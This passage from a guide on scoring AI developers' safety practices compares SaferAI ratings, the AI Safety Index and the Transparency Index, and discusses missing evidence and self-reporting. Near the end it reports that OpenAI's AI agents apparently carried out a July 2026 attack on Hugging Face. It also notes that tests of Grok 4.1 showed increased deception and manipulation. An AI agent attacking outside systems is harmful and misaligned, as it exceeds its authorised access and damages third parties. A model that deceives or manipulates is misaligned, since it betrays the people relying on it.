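| Developer | Risk identification | Risk analysis and evaluation | Risk treatment | Risk governance | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 26% | 21% | 41% | 49% | 34% |
| OpenAI | 32% | 28% | 38% | 35% | 33% |
| G42 | 17% | 18% | 24% | 38% | 24% |
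| Meta | 23% | 27% | 20% | 15% | 21% |
| Google DeepMind | 22% | 21% | 27% | 12% | 20% |
| Microsoft | 7% | 13% | 28% | 25% | 18% |
| Amazon | 11% | 16% | 23% | 21% | 18% |
| xAI | 22% | 21% | 5% | 16% | 16% |
| NVIDIA | 14% | 11% | 14% | 23% | 16% |
| Magic | 12% | 14% | 8% | 10% | 11% |
| Naver | 7% | 7% | 8% | 18% | 10% |
| Cohere | 7% | 5% | 12% | 7% | 8% |
| Median | 16% | 17% | 21% | 20% | 18% |
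| Best practice of all twelve | 47% | 39% | 54% | 75% | 54% |

Companies with the same total can have quite different frameworks. xAI and NVIDIA both scored 16%, but xAI did better on identifying risks and worse on reducing them (5%, against NVIDIA's 14%). A buyer who cares most about safeguards would learn more from the risk treatment column than from the total.

Stelling and colleagues calculated the 54% in the bottom row by taking the highest score any company achieved on each criterion and applying the usual weights. The figure is useful for answering a developer that calls a higher score unrealistic, although the researchers acknowledge that a practice that works for one company might not suit another. The 75% for governance shows that good examples exist for most of what SaferAI wants in that area, even though the median company scored 20%. The figure for risk analysis is only 39%,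 so companies have no good example to copy on many of those criteria.

G42, a company based in Abu Dhabi, came third, and Stelling and colleagues disclose that SaferAI had helped to write its framework. A framework written with SaferAI's help would naturally cover what SaferAI looks for, so the connection doesn't show that they scored G42 generously. On the criterion about a management committee for risk, for example, G42 scored 90% and no other company scored above 25%. But a user comparing G42 with Meta or Google DeepMind should know that only G42 had help from the organisation that set the test.

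SaferAI updated its ratings in July 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute. The table above records the earlier assessment and is mainly useful for seeing how the method works. Readers making a decision about a developer now can find the updated scores on SaferAI's ratings page.

### The AI Safety Index's expert grades

The summer 2026 AI Safety Index has 37 criteria in six domains. Six criteria cover risk assessment, nine cover current harms, ten cover information sharing, and four each cover safety frameworks, existential safety (preparation for extreme risks from future systems), and governance and accountability. The Future of Life Institute collected evidence until 3 June 2026, then sent seven reviewers grading sheets that explained each criterion and presented the evidence on each company. The reviewers included the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Sharon Li and the governance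 researcher Robert Trager.

Each reviewer read the evidence for the domains that matched their expertise and gave every company a single letter grade per domain, rather than scoring the 37 criteria one by one. The sheets described what each grade required in absolute terms, so the reviewers were not supposed to grade on a curve. They could weight the criteria within a domain as they saw fit.

That freedom matters in governance, where three of the four criteria concern whistleblowing and the other concerns the company's legal structure. Suppose a company earns an A for its structure and a D on each of the three whistleblowing criteria. The instructions allow a reviewer to count all four equally, which gives 1.75 on the American grade scale, roughly a C-, or to give the structure as much weight as the other three together, which gives 2.5, between a C+ and a B-.

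The institute turns the letters into numbers, with 4.3 for an A+, 4.0 for an A, 3.7 for an A-, 3.3 for a B+ and so on down to 0 for an F. It averages the reviewers' grades to get a score for each domain, then averages the six domain scores:

Overall score = (risk assessment + current harms + safety frameworks + existential safety + governance + information sharing) ÷ 6

Each domain counts for a sixth of the total score, so a criterion in a domain with few criteria usually counts for more than one in a domain with many. If reviewers weighted criteria equally within domains, each governance criterion would count for about 4.2% of the total and each information-sharing criterion for about 1.7%.

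The table gives the published results, along with the average obtained by turning each company's six published letters back into numbers.

| Company | Overall grade | Score | Average of the six letters | Risk assessment | Current harms | Safety frameworks | Existential safety | Governance | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | 2.55 | C+ | B- | B- | D+ | B | B+ |
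| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | 2.10 | C+ | C | C+ | D+ | C | B- |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | 1.95 | C+ | C | C | D | C- | B- |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | 1.05 | D+ | D- | C- | F | D+ | D+ |
| Z.ai | D- | 0.88 | 0.57 | F | C- | D- | F | F | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | 0.87 | 0.68 | F | C- | D- | F | D- | D |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | 0.45 | D- | F | D | F | F | D |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | 0.23 | F | D- | F | F | F | D- |
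| Mistral | F | 0.33 | 0.12 | F | F | F | F | F | D- |

Anthropic's letter grades convert to 2.3, 2.7, 2.7, 1.3, 3.0 and 3.3, which average 2.55, but its reported score is 2.66. The other eight companies' letter grades also average less than their reported scores. This is probably because the institute calculates the overall score from unrounded domain scores, but rounds each domain score down to get a letter. For example, if two reviewers gave a company a D and an F in one domain, the average would be 0.5 and the published letter would be an F, worth 0. The institute seems to round overall grades down too, since it gave Anthropic a C+ for a 2.66, just below the 2.7 needed for a B-.

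Converting scores to letter grades loses enough information to change the order of companies. Z.ai scored 0.88 and Alibaba Cloud 0.87, but Alibaba's letters have the higher average. Their letters differ only in governance, where Alibaba got a D- and Z.ai an F. An F covers everything below 0.7, so Z.ai could have been close to passing that domain, and it must have scored slightly higher than Alibaba in another domain where both got the same letter. In risk assessment, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all got a C+, although the institute reports that OpenAI led the domain.

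This is a problem for users who want to drop a domain or give it more weight. A fund that cares only about risk assessment and safety frameworks can't calculate an exact score from the published letters, and has to treat companies with the same letter as tied. The institute could solve this by publishing the unrounded domain scores, which would not reveal individual reviewers' grades.

Users also need to check which grade scale they are reading. The Future of Life Institute's web page for the index lists only whole letters, from 4.0 for an A to 0 for an F, while its two-page summary includes pluses and minuses. The published grades match the summary's scale.

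The institute publishes the index twice a year. The summer 2026 grades, which followed the winter 2025 edition, were still the latest in early October 2026.

### The Transparency Index's points

The 2025 Transparency Index is the simplest of the three to calculate because a company gets one point for each criterion it satisfies, up to 100. Thirty-four criteria cover what goes into a model, such as data and computing power. Another 30 cover the model itself, including its risks and safeguards, and 36 cover how people use it and what the company does after release. For each criterion, Wan and colleagues wrote a definition, notes on what would earn the point and an example of a sufficient answer.

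One criterion is whether outsiders can reproduce a company's risk evaluation. To get the point, a company has to release both the code and the prompts it used. A long description of the tests is not enough. Only IBM got the point. A company that published its code but not its prompts would score the same as one that published nothing, whereas SaferAI's scale would allow partial credit.

A company can get the point without disclosing the fact in question. For example, a developer that trains its model on another company's computers may not know how much energy the training used. Wan and colleagues give it the point if it says so and names the company that has the figure. They also generally give the point when a contract forbids disclosure, provided the developer is clear about the restriction. This is fair to the developer, but a user who needs the energy figure will need to read the developer's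 answer as well as the score.

Two members of the team independently scored each company on each criterion. They agreed on 89.4% of their 1,300 pairs of judgements (their inter-rater agreement) and discussed the other 138 until they reached a consensus. At SaferAI, one researcher first scored three dimensions and another scored governance, then two more reviewed all the scores. The reviewers could catch mistakes, but because they started from someone else's scores, their agreement would be weaker evidence that the rubric was clear.

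Wan and colleagues then sent every company, including the six that had not submitted reports, its provisional scores and gave it a week to make an initial response. Many companies followed up with long email exchanges and meetings. On average, companies clarified, corrected or updated their disclosures on 18.9 criteria and gained 9.71 points. AI21 Labs gained 19 points, going from 47 to a final score of 66.

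Across the thirteen companies, the replies added about 126 points, nearly as many as the 138 judgements on which the scorers had first disagreed. Without them, the average score would have been about 31 instead of 40.69. Replying let companies correct mistakes, but it also favoured those with staff who had time to answer.

Wan and colleagues sort the companies into three groups with average scores of 78, 36 and 15. IBM scored highest with 95 points, and xAI and Midjourney scored lowest with 14 each. The table shows the groups and the points each company earned in three areas closely related to safety.

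| Company | Group by total score | Risks (out of 5) | Safeguards built into the model (out of 5) | Monitoring after release (out of 7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | Top | 5 | 4 | 7 |
| Writer | Top | 2 | 2 | 6 |
| AI21 Labs | Top | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| Anthropic | Middle | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Google | Middle | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Amazon | Middle | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| OpenAI | Middle | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| DeepSeek | Middle | 1 | 1 | 0 |
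| Meta | Middle | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Alibaba | Middle | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Mistral | Bottom | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| Midjourney | Bottom | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| xAI | Bottom | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The total counts every kind of disclosure equally. A company earns one point for publishing its terms of use, which all thirteen do, and one for a reproducible risk evaluation. Four criteria were so easy that every company met them, which gave xAI four of its 14 points. Alibaba is in the middle group although it got no points in any of the three areas, while Mistral got four points in those areas and is in the bottom group.

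Mistral and Midjourney got none of the 34 points for what goes into a model, while IBM got all of them. That gap could matter to a purchaser worried about copyright in the training data, but someone worried that a model might help build a weapon would learn little from it and more from the answers on risks and safeguards.

### What each method gains and gives up

SaferAI scores only what a developer's framework promises, so it gives no credit when an outside organisation actually tests a model for dangerous capabilities before release. One criterion, worth at most 0.75 points out of 100, covers whether the framework commits to having outsiders carry out or repeat the developer's capability tests. Anthropic scored 50% on this criterion and OpenAI 25%.

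In the AI Safety Index, outside testing before release is one of the six criteria for risk assessment. If a reviewer weighted all six equally, this testing would count for about 2.8% of the total. The reviewer could also consider how much access the testers had, whether the company paid them and what they found. In the Transparency Index, a company could get one point for naming the outsiders who tested the model before release, and another for naming those it hired to assess risks. It would get the same points whether the testers worked for a day or three months.

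A detailed rubric is the best of the three for showing a developer what to change, because each low score comes with a reason and a suggestion. It is also the easiest to challenge, as the two scores for OpenAI and xAI show. But it takes a lot of work. SaferAI's team wrote more than 100,000 words of reasons and suggestions for its 780 scores. The weights also reflect the team's own view of what matters, and the many levels of averaging can make a broad judgement look like an exact measurement. Anthropic's one-point lead over OpenAI is too small to justify choosing one over the other.

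Reviewers who use expert judgement can consider evidence that nobody expected when writing the criteria. They can also give a company's conduct more weight than its written policy, or allow for the country it operates in. Alibaba Cloud, Z.ai and DeepSeek have no published safety framework, and the Future of Life Institute says their ratings largely reflect Chinese regulation. But the reviewers gave Alibaba and Z.ai a D- for safety frameworks and DeepSeek an F. They may have had good reasons, such as the incident-response arrangements that the institute credits to Z.ai. However, the individual grades are confidential and the reviewers could choose their own weights, so an outsider can't work out why the grades differ.

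Expert grading also requires fewer decisions. Seven reviewers grading nine companies in six domains would give at most 378 letter grades, and they gave fewer because some did not cover every domain. The institute sent out the grading sheets on 3 June and published the index in July, whereas Wan and colleagues began scoring in July 2025 and released their results in December.

Counting is easy to understand and check. Anyone can see whether IBM's answer on energy use contains a figure. But a yes-or-no question can't easily capture quality, and a company can reach a respectable total through disclosures that have little to do with safety.

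The safety framework domain allows a closer comparison of a rubric with expert judgement, because the institute took the domain's criteria and some of its evidence from SaferAI but had its own panel do the grading. The panel gave Anthropic a B-, whereas Stelling and colleagues had given it 34%. Anthropic had revised its framework in between, so the two results are for different versions, but much of the gap probably comes from the scales. SaferAI's 100% is an ideal drawn from industries with decades of practice in managing risk, so a company can be well ahead of its competitors and still score 34%. If a purchaser read SaferAI's percentages as school exam marks, all twelve companies would fail.

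A small team making its own list could combine methods. Yes-or-no questions suit facts, such as whether a system card exists for the model on offer. For quality, the team could define three or four levels for each criterion and have two people score each one separately. If the team also wants an expert's overall opinion, it can print that opinion and the reasons for it beside the scores, so that users who disagree with the expert can still use the scores.

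## Handling missing information

Whichever scoring method they use, list-makers will find no evidence on some criteria for some developers. The rule for scoring these gaps can decide which developer ranks first, so it is best to choose the rule before seeing the results.

### Why evidence is missing

A list-maker might have nothing to enter for a criterion because the developer doesn't do what the criterion describes, the developer does it but hasn't disclosed it, the criterion doesn't apply to the developer, or the researcher missed the evidence.

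Companies rarely announce what they don't do, so it is hard to confirm that a practice doesn't exist. The Future of Life Institute reported in 2026 that none of the nine companies it reviewed had run human uplift trials on the flagship models it assessed. These trials are controlled experiments that measure how much a model helps people cause harm. But the institute relied on public documents and survey answers, so it would not have known about a trial that a company did not disclose.

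Companies sometimes say that they are withholding information. According to Wan and colleagues, Amazon acknowledged that it did not disclose the information for 33 of the 100 criteria in the 2025 Transparency Index, and Google did so for 30. Anthropic said the information was proprietary for 27. Google sometimes gave more specific reasons, such as the risk that figures on computing power would reveal trade secrets. From such an answer, a researcher can conclude that there is no public document to find, but may not be able to tell whether the practice exists. For example, Amazon wrote that it does not publicly disclose versioning protocols for its Nova models, so it could have a private protocol or none at all.

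Questions that don't apply can distort scores in either direction. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) assessed 16 companies on eight commitments that the White House had secured from 2023 onwards. They divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no criteria, four of which concerned watermarks and other ways to show where audio and images came from. Fourteen companies got full marks on these four, in many cases because they made no audio or image models.

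A company could gain up to four points out of 30 from criteria that don't apply to it because it doesn't make the type of model they cover. Five companies finished with 11 points, or 36.7%. If four of a company's 11 points came from these criteria, removing the criteria would leave it with seven points out of 26, or 27%. Removing a criterion that doesn't apply is fairer than giving full marks or zero for it, provided the list-maker notes the change.

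Researchers also miss documents. Wang and colleagues note that companies often remove documents from their websites or bury important ones several layers deep. The quickest check is to send the company a list of its blanks and ask about them. The list-maker should then record the reason for each remaining blank, or "unknown" if nobody can tell.

When a criterion concerns harm, missing information can make a company look good. Some of the Future of Life Institute's reviewers found little to evaluate on governance at DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral. Others pointed out that nobody had reported retaliation against whistleblowers at these companies. The lack of reports is weak evidence in a company's favour, because staff who have no safe way to complain may not complain.

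### Three ways to score an unknown

For each developer, the AI Pluralism Index gives a score that counts unknowns as zero, a "known-only" score that leaves them out, and a score that counts them as full marks. It also gives coverage, the share of criteria with evidence, which doesn't measure whether the disclosed claims are true.

Suppose a list has *n* criteria, each scored from 0 to 1, and the list-maker has evidence on *k* of them. *S* is the sum of those *k* scores. The table uses two hypothetical developers. The list-maker has evidence on six of ten criteria for Developer A, which averages 0.8 on those six, and on all ten for Developer B, which averages 0.6.

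| Measure | Formula | Developer A | Developer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unknown counts as zero | S ÷ n | 4.8 ÷ 10 = 0.48 | 6 ÷ 10 = 0.60 |
| Unknown is left out | S ÷ k | 4.8 ÷ 6 = 0.80 | 6 ÷ 10 = 0.60 |
| Unknown counts as full marks | (S + n − k) ÷ n | 8.8 ÷ 10 = 0.88 | 6 ÷ 10 = 0.60 |
| Coverage | k ÷ n | 60% | 100% |

B leads if unknowns count as zero, and A leads under the other two treatments. A would have to average more than 0.3 on its four missing criteria to overtake B, because 4.8 + (4 × 0.3) = 6, which is B's total. Leaving the unknowns out is the same as assuming A would average 0.8 on them, as it does on the rest.

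That assumption is usually generous, because companies have more reason to publish good news than bad. Wan and colleagues found that 12 of 13 companies disclosed evaluations of their models' capabilities, which help sell the models, but only four evaluated risks before release and reported the results at the time. Leaving unknowns out also rewards a company for withdrawing unflattering documents. Suppose B's average of 0.6 came from scores of 0.9 on five criteria and 0.3 on the other five. If B took down the documents behind the low scores, its average would rise to 0.90 if unknowns were left out, but fall to 0.45 if they were counted as zero.

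For some criteria, zero is the right score when information is missing. A scorer can read an entire safety framework and confirm that it contains no promise to halt development. SaferAI's 0% scores are of this kind. Undisclosed information can also score zero in the Transparency Index, because the index measures disclosure. A zero is harder to justify when a criterion concerns what a company does and the only evidence is what it publishes.

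Giving full marks for missing information provides a useful upper limit, though few purchasers would rely on the resulting score. With complete evidence, a developer's score would fall between its scores under the zero and full-marks treatments. The gap between those scores is 1 minus coverage, or 0.40 for A. Mushkani calls the known-only score a midpoint, which is misleading because the middle of A's range is 0.68 and its known-only score is 0.80.

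The index calculates these scores separately for each of four areas, including transparency and accountability, and averages the results. The known-only formula divides by zero if an area has no evidence, so anyone copying the method needs a rule for that case.

Coverage in the index's pilot ranged from about 15% to 40%, with a median near 18%. At the median, a developer's lowest and highest possible scores are about 0.82 apart on a scale from 0 to 1. OpenAI had the highest known-only score, 0.32, with coverage of about 40%, followed by Anthropic with 0.20 and about 28%. If coverage was even across the four areas, OpenAI's score could be anywhere from 0.13 to 0.73 and Anthropic's from 0.06 to 0.78, so Anthropic would score higher than OpenAI if unknowns counted as full marks.

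These known-only scores are surprisingly low for a measure meant to exclude missing answers, and the scoring rules may be part of the reason. An unknown answer to a yes-or-no question counts as missing, but on criteria that allow partial credit, finding no verifiable document counts as zero. The same unsuccessful search could therefore count as missing on one criterion and as zero on another, where it would also raise coverage. A list-maker can avoid this by using zero only when there is evidence that the answer is no, and "unknown" when there is no evidence either way.

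For purchasing and safety-critical uses, Mushkani recommends the score that counts unknowns as zero. This score suits purchasers because they can ask a supplier to fill the gaps before they sign. For both uses, Mushkani also recommends minimum levels for the overall score, each area and coverage, but gives no figures. Mushkani advises purchasers to ask suppliers for the documents behind their scores. At a minimum, a supplier should have published a process for reporting and handling security vulnerabilities, a complaints channel with stated response times, and a current system card. For research comparisons, Mushkani recommends the known-only score with the full range and the coverage of each area.

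### Silence about the security of model weights

Wang and colleagues counted unknowns as zero when they assessed how companies protect their models' weights. They gave a company one point for each of three measures shown in public documents available by the end of 2024: cybersecurity for its weights, a programme to detect insider threats, and limits on which staff could access the weights. Eleven of the 16 companies got no points, and the average score was 17%. They also give the average as 22.9%, but it can't exceed 21%, because 11 companies scored zero and none scored above 66.7%.

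The Future of Life Institute, by contrast, left spending on weight security out of its index because companies rarely disclose it.

There is a good case for scoring undisclosed information as zero. The companies made their commitments in public and control what they publish. Wang and colleagues argue that most could reveal more without weakening their security, since at least one company had met each of the three criteria. A zero also gives companies a reason to publish. IBM got no points for weight security in the White House study, but it later disclosed enough to earn the 2025 Transparency Index's point for measures against theft. Eight of the index's 13 companies earned that point, and Wan and colleagues say the index led to some of the disclosures. Anthropic and Google were among the eight, although both had cited security as a reason for withholding other information.

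But a company can have good reasons not to disclose its defences. A detailed account could help an attacker, and the company may not be free to reveal what it has shared with a government or another company. Apart from one commitment on public reporting, the companies had not promised to publish anything. Some of them also do little model development, so they may have few weights to protect. A company with excellent secret defences would have scored 0%, the same as a company with none. The study therefore supports the claim that 11 companies had published no adequate evidence, but it doesn't show that they broke their promise.

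Leaving security out of the screen avoids penalising companies that prudently withhold details about it, and it keeps the criteria the same for every company. But it also means that companies with poor security are not penalised.

A compromise is to ask only whether a developer describes in general terms how it protects its weights, and to label this a disclosure criterion. Wan and colleagues believe companies can give the detail their own criterion requires with little or no loss of security. A company's spending is much harder to find, so the institute's reason for leaving it out still holds.

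### Companies that do not answer

Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai answered the Future of Life Institute's 2026 survey. They also took the top five places in the index, with an average score of 1.83. The four companies that didn't answer (Alibaba Cloud, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral) averaged 0.58.

Answering the survey probably raised a company's score a little. Taking part is one of the ten criteria for information sharing, so it would be worth up to about 0.07 points overall if reviewers weighted those criteria equally. That is small compared with the difference between the two averages, but larger than the 0.01 points by which Z.ai finished ahead of Alibaba. The survey also let companies describe unpublished whistleblowing policies, so a company that didn't answer could lose credit both for not taking part and for the evidence it didn't supply.

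Much of the evidence against the four companies came from outside the survey. Mistral and DeepSeek did badly on safety benchmarks, which outsiders can run without a company's help. xAI fell from fourth place to seventh in the first edition for which it did not submit answers, but reviewers also criticised it for reported harms involving its Grok model. List-makers should show beside each score whether the company answered the survey, and if they give credit for answering, they should count it only once.

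### Reports that companies prepare themselves

In the 2025 Transparency Index, the seven companies that prepared their own reports averaged about 54 points, while the six whose reports the researchers prepared averaged 25.

Part of this gap probably comes from who prepared the report. A company can reveal things that outsiders can't find, such as how it organises the teams that build its model. Wan and colleagues found that on 59% of the criteria about what goes into a model, only companies that had prepared their own reports earned the point. The figure was 17% for criteria about the model itself and 22% for those about its use and what the company does after release.

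But the companies that prepared reports were probably more open to begin with. Wan and colleagues compared the two groups on six criteria that depend on inherently public information, such as open weights, which researchers could find without help. Companies that prepared their own reports averaged 4.6 points and the others 3.5. Every company scored on its terms of use and its log of changes to the model, so the difference came entirely from the other four criteria, which averaged 2.6 and 1.5 points in total. That is a large difference in openness, but four criteria are too few to determine how much of the 29-point gap it explains.

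The groups also had different customers. All four companies that sell mainly to businesses (IBM, Writer, AI21 Labs and Amazon) prepared their own reports, and business customers have more use for details about training data and risks. IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs scored 95, 72 and 66. The other four companies that prepared reports, Google, Amazon, OpenAI and Meta, averaged 36.5. Anthropic scored 46, more than any of those four, although the researchers prepared its report. Anthropic discussed its provisional scores with them at length, so the two groups weren't fully distinct.

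Score changes from the previous year are also hard to explain by reporting alone. Anthropic and Mistral prepared their own reports in 2024 but not in 2025. Anthropic's score fell by five points and Mistral's by 37. Meta prepared its own report both years, but its score still fell by 29. The criteria also changed, so these figures don't isolate the effect of reporting. Researchers could measure that effect by first compiling a report on every company themselves, then counting how many points each company's own report added.

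### How well AI agents find evidence

A second search can reduce the number of blanks caused by oversight. Wan and colleagues ran an AI agent alongside their own search for six companies. The agent did better than the researchers for five of them and equally well for Alibaba, where the agent found more on 16 criteria and the researchers found more on another 16. Depending on the company, the agent found information the researchers had missed on 8 to 17 criteria and missed information they had found on 4 to 16.

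The agent's weakness at close reading showed on criteria about what goes into a model. For each company, it found more than the researchers on at most one of these criteria and less on up to eight. On criteria about how people use a model and what the company does after release, the agent found more than the researchers on 3 to 14 criteria per company, including 14 for Alibaba and 12 for Mistral.

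Not all of these finds would have changed a score, but experts spent weeks searching and still missed evidence for every company, so one failed search is weak evidence that a practice doesn't exist. The comparison dates from 2025, and newer models may make fewer mistakes, but a person still needs to check what they find because irrelevant material could earn a company an undeserved point.

Wang and colleagues used a simpler tool for the White House study. For each of the 480 company-criterion pairs, they used a script to ask Perplexity, an AI search service, what the company had done since the start of 2023 and to request links. They reviewed each linked document themselves and used the results only to supplement their own search.

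Two separate searches can also be used to estimate how much both missed. Suppose a researcher finds evidence on 40 criteria and an agent finds it on 35, with 28 in common. The agent found 70% of what the researcher found (28 out of 40). If it also found 70% of all the available evidence, then evidence exists on about 50 criteria (35 ÷ 0.7). Together they covered 47, so they probably missed about three. The real number will be higher if people and agents tend to overlook the same hard-to-find documents.

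### When coverage is too low to rank

A list-maker can safely rank one developer above another if the first developer's lowest possible score, with unknowns counted as zero, is higher than the second's highest possible score, with unknowns counted as full marks. No missing evidence could then reverse the order. Ranking developers A and B does not meet this test because B's score of 0.60 lies within A's range of 0.48 to 0.88.

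Two developers can also pass the test only if their coverage figures add up to more than 100%, which means more than 50% each if their coverage is equal. This is because a developer's score can't be higher than its coverage when unknowns count as zero, and can't be lower than the share of criteria without evidence when unknowns count as full marks. The highest coverage in the AI Pluralism Index's pilot was about 40%, so no two developers in it could pass.

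Even when coverage is above 50%, the leader needs a large advantage on the criteria with evidence for its lead to hold whatever the missing values are. If two developers have the same coverage, the gap between their known-only scores must exceed (1 − coverage) ÷ coverage.

| Coverage of both developers | Lead needed in known-only scores |
|---|---|
| 90% | More than 0.11 |
| 80% | More than 0.25 |
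| 70% | More than 0.43 |
| 60% | More than 0.67 |
| 50% or less | No lead is enough |

If some criteria count for more than others, coverage should be the share of the total weight for which there is evidence.

This test is strict because it allows for one developer failing every missing criterion and the other passing every one. When both developers have coverage above 50%, a list-maker can reasonably relax the test by calculating how well one would have to do on its missing criteria to change the order, then judging whether that is likely. The list-maker should not rank a developer with coverage of 50% or less, but should still publish that developer's evidence and range of possible scores.

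Unranked developers should appear under a heading such as "insufficient evidence", and users should not treat being unranked as better than a low rank. Otherwise a developer near the bottom could avoid its low rank by withdrawing documents until its coverage fell to 50%. A purchaser can refuse to buy from an unranked developer until it has answered enough questions to be ranked.

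## Checking what developers say about themselves

A developer with evidence on every criterion can still receive the wrong score, because it wrote most of that evidence itself. A scorer who takes developers' documents at face value can give too low a score to a careful developer that publishes little, and too high a score to one that promises much and does little.

### Two opposite errors

Suppose a list scores developers on ten safety practices and accepts their published documents without checking them. Elm, a hypothetical developer, carries out eight of the practices but has published evidence of only three, so it scores 3 out of 10. Fir, another hypothetical developer, scores 8 because its documents describe eight practices, though it carries out only three. A purchaser who trusted the list would choose Fir, even though Elm carries out more of the practices.

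Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that SaferAI's assessment could contain both errors, and that without independent audits outsiders can't tell which developers the errors affect. They argue that developers should document the practices SaferAI looks for, even if detailed promises expose them to legal claims. Their argument is a good reason to give Elm's framework a low score, but it doesn't help a purchaser who wants to know how Elm behaves.

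The Future of Life Institute writes that it can't verify companies' claims and has to assume that official reports are truthful, which it calls a significant limitation given the stakes. Yet it found that reassuring messages from the leaders of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI didn't match the companies' commercial conduct or their positions on legislation. It concluded that stated commitments were "an unreliable proxy for actual safety practice". If that is right, readers should be cautious about any grade that rests mainly on what those companies wrote.

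### Promises and practice

xAI's broken promise to share evaluation results is an unusually easy case to check, because anyone could look for Grok 4's model card and find that it was missing. According to Stelling and colleagues, Grok 4 also exceeded the cybersecurity thresholds in a draft of xAI's framework, and the final version left those thresholds out.

xAI did publish a card for a later model, Grok 4.1. The Future of Life Institute notes that the card gave test results, including increases in deception and manipulation, but did not assign the model a level of risk. One of its criticisms of xAI was that no procedure connected a breached threshold to a decision about release. A scorer could therefore record that xAI now publishes a card and still have no evidence that the results affect what it releases.

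A developer's own documents sometimes reveal gaps between its general process and what it did for a particular model. Anthropic says its general process for assessing risk includes human uplift trials, and it ran two for Claude Opus 4.6. One tested whether the model could act as a creative expert biologist, and the other tested whether it helped people with doctorates work out a difficult virology protocol. For Opus 4.7, Anthropic relied instead on expert testers, long tasks and automated tests of knowledge and skill. A scorer who read only the general description would credit Opus 4.7 with a trial that Anthropic never ran on it.

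Outsiders find it harder to check how a company treats its staff. In the institute's 2026 survey, OpenAI said its whistleblowing team could investigate senior managers and hire outside experts without approval. Reviewers for the institute still judged the whistleblowing records of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Alibaba inconsistent with policy. Some of their evidence was complaints and allegations, which don't prove retaliation but are a good reason not to give a company full marks for its policy alone.

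Hugging Face, OpenAI and an outside investigator, METR, each gave an account of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. According to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), OpenAI found on 20 July that its own AI agents had probably carried it out. METR published a separate investigation on 26 August, the same day as OpenAI's report, and found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had taken part.

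The victim had made the attack public before OpenAI knew that its agents were responsible. A list-maker who followed only OpenAI's announcements would have learned of it at least four days late. METR's report also gave readers a second account to compare with OpenAI's. The Future of Life Institute had stopped collecting evidence on 3 June, so its C grade for OpenAI doesn't account for the attack or the company's response.

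### How much credit evidence should earn

Mushkani gives a practice a score of 1 if a recent public document states its scope and who is responsible for it, and if an outsider has verified the practice or could reproduce it. A practice scores 0.5 if the evidence is partial and 0 if there is no verifiable document.

A list-maker can adapt this by separating a test of the model from an audit of the developer. The credits below are suggestions, and another list-maker could reasonably choose different ones.

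| Evidence | Example | Suggested credit |
|---|---|---|
| Bare claim | A blog post says that experts tested the model | 0 |
| Dated document | A system card names the model version and gives the developer's tests and results | 0.5 |
| Outside test | A named organisation tests the model, and its main findings are public | 0.75 |
| Published audit | A named auditor examines the developer's own work and publishes the scope, method, findings and deadlines for fixing problems | 1 |

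If outsiders have audited all three of Elm's published practices, Elm still scores 3. Fir's eight documents now earn 0.5 each, so its score falls from 8 to 4. The scale removes most of Fir's undeserved lead, but Elm can't get credit for the five practices it keeps private unless it publishes evidence of them.

These credits apply to criteria about practice. On a criterion about commitments, a clear promise in a dated framework should earn full marks, because the framework is where the developer makes the commitment. An audit could show whether the developer kept the promise, but that belongs under a separate criterion.

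Testing a model from outside is different from auditing the developer's own tests. An outside tester might find that a model can't complete a cyberattack, but not check whether the developer's tests would have caught a model that could. The Future of Life Institute therefore has separate criteria for outside testing and for independent review of the developer's evaluations. It found that almost no company obtained a truly independent review. One of its reviewers wrote that Anthropic had "no independent audit", and Google DeepMind received a similar criticism.

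The top level of the scale will therefore be almost empty for now. It is still worth keeping, because developers would have no reason to commission an audit if they could get full marks without one. Illinois's SB 315 requires independent audits, so they may become more common.

A scale also needs a clear rule for weak documents. Mushkani is inconsistent about claims to meet a technical standard. One passage gives partial credit to a claim with no scope or date, but another requires both. The stricter rule is better, since nobody can check a claim without knowing which product it covers.

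When a developer's public claims conflict, Mushkani takes the more cautious reading and records the discrepancy. A scorer following that rule would give Grok 4 no credit for sharing evaluation results, even though xAI's framework clearly promised to share them. The entry should name both documents so that xAI can reply and readers can see why the promise received no credit.

### What makes an evaluator independent

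How much credit a developer gets for an outside test should depend on who ran it. The Future of Life Institute's 2026 survey usefully distinguishes three kinds of tie between an evaluator and a developer. A financial tie could be a fee or a shareholding, and a governance tie could be a seat on the evaluator's board. The third is a material commercial dependency, which exists if losing the developer's business would seriously damage the evaluator.

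OpenAI's answers were about GPT-5.5. The company named two government bodies, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the UK AI Security Institute, along with several private organisations.

| Evaluator | Did OpenAI say it had no financial ties? | No governance ties? | No commercial dependency? |
|---|---|---|---|
| US CAISI | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| UK AI Security Institute | Yes | Yes | Yes |
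| METR | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Apollo Research | Not stated | Yes | Not stated |
| Irregular | Not stated | Yes | Not stated |
| SecureBio | Not stated | Yes | Not stated |
| Gray Swan | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| FAR.AI | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |

OpenAI also gives outside evaluators who need them free credits to use its models. It doesn't count these as a financial incentive, because the evaluators use them mainly for the tests. That seems fair for credits spent on testing, but a list-maker should ask whether an evaluator can use them for other work.

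METR has the cleanest record of the private organisations in the table, which is a reason to give weight to its report on the Hugging Face attack. But it did not evaluate GPT-5.5 directly, partly because it was already working with OpenAI on a pilot for regular, longer-term risk assessments. Readers should know about this relationship, though it needn't cause bias. The information in the table also comes from OpenAI, so a careful list-maker would ask the evaluators the same questions.

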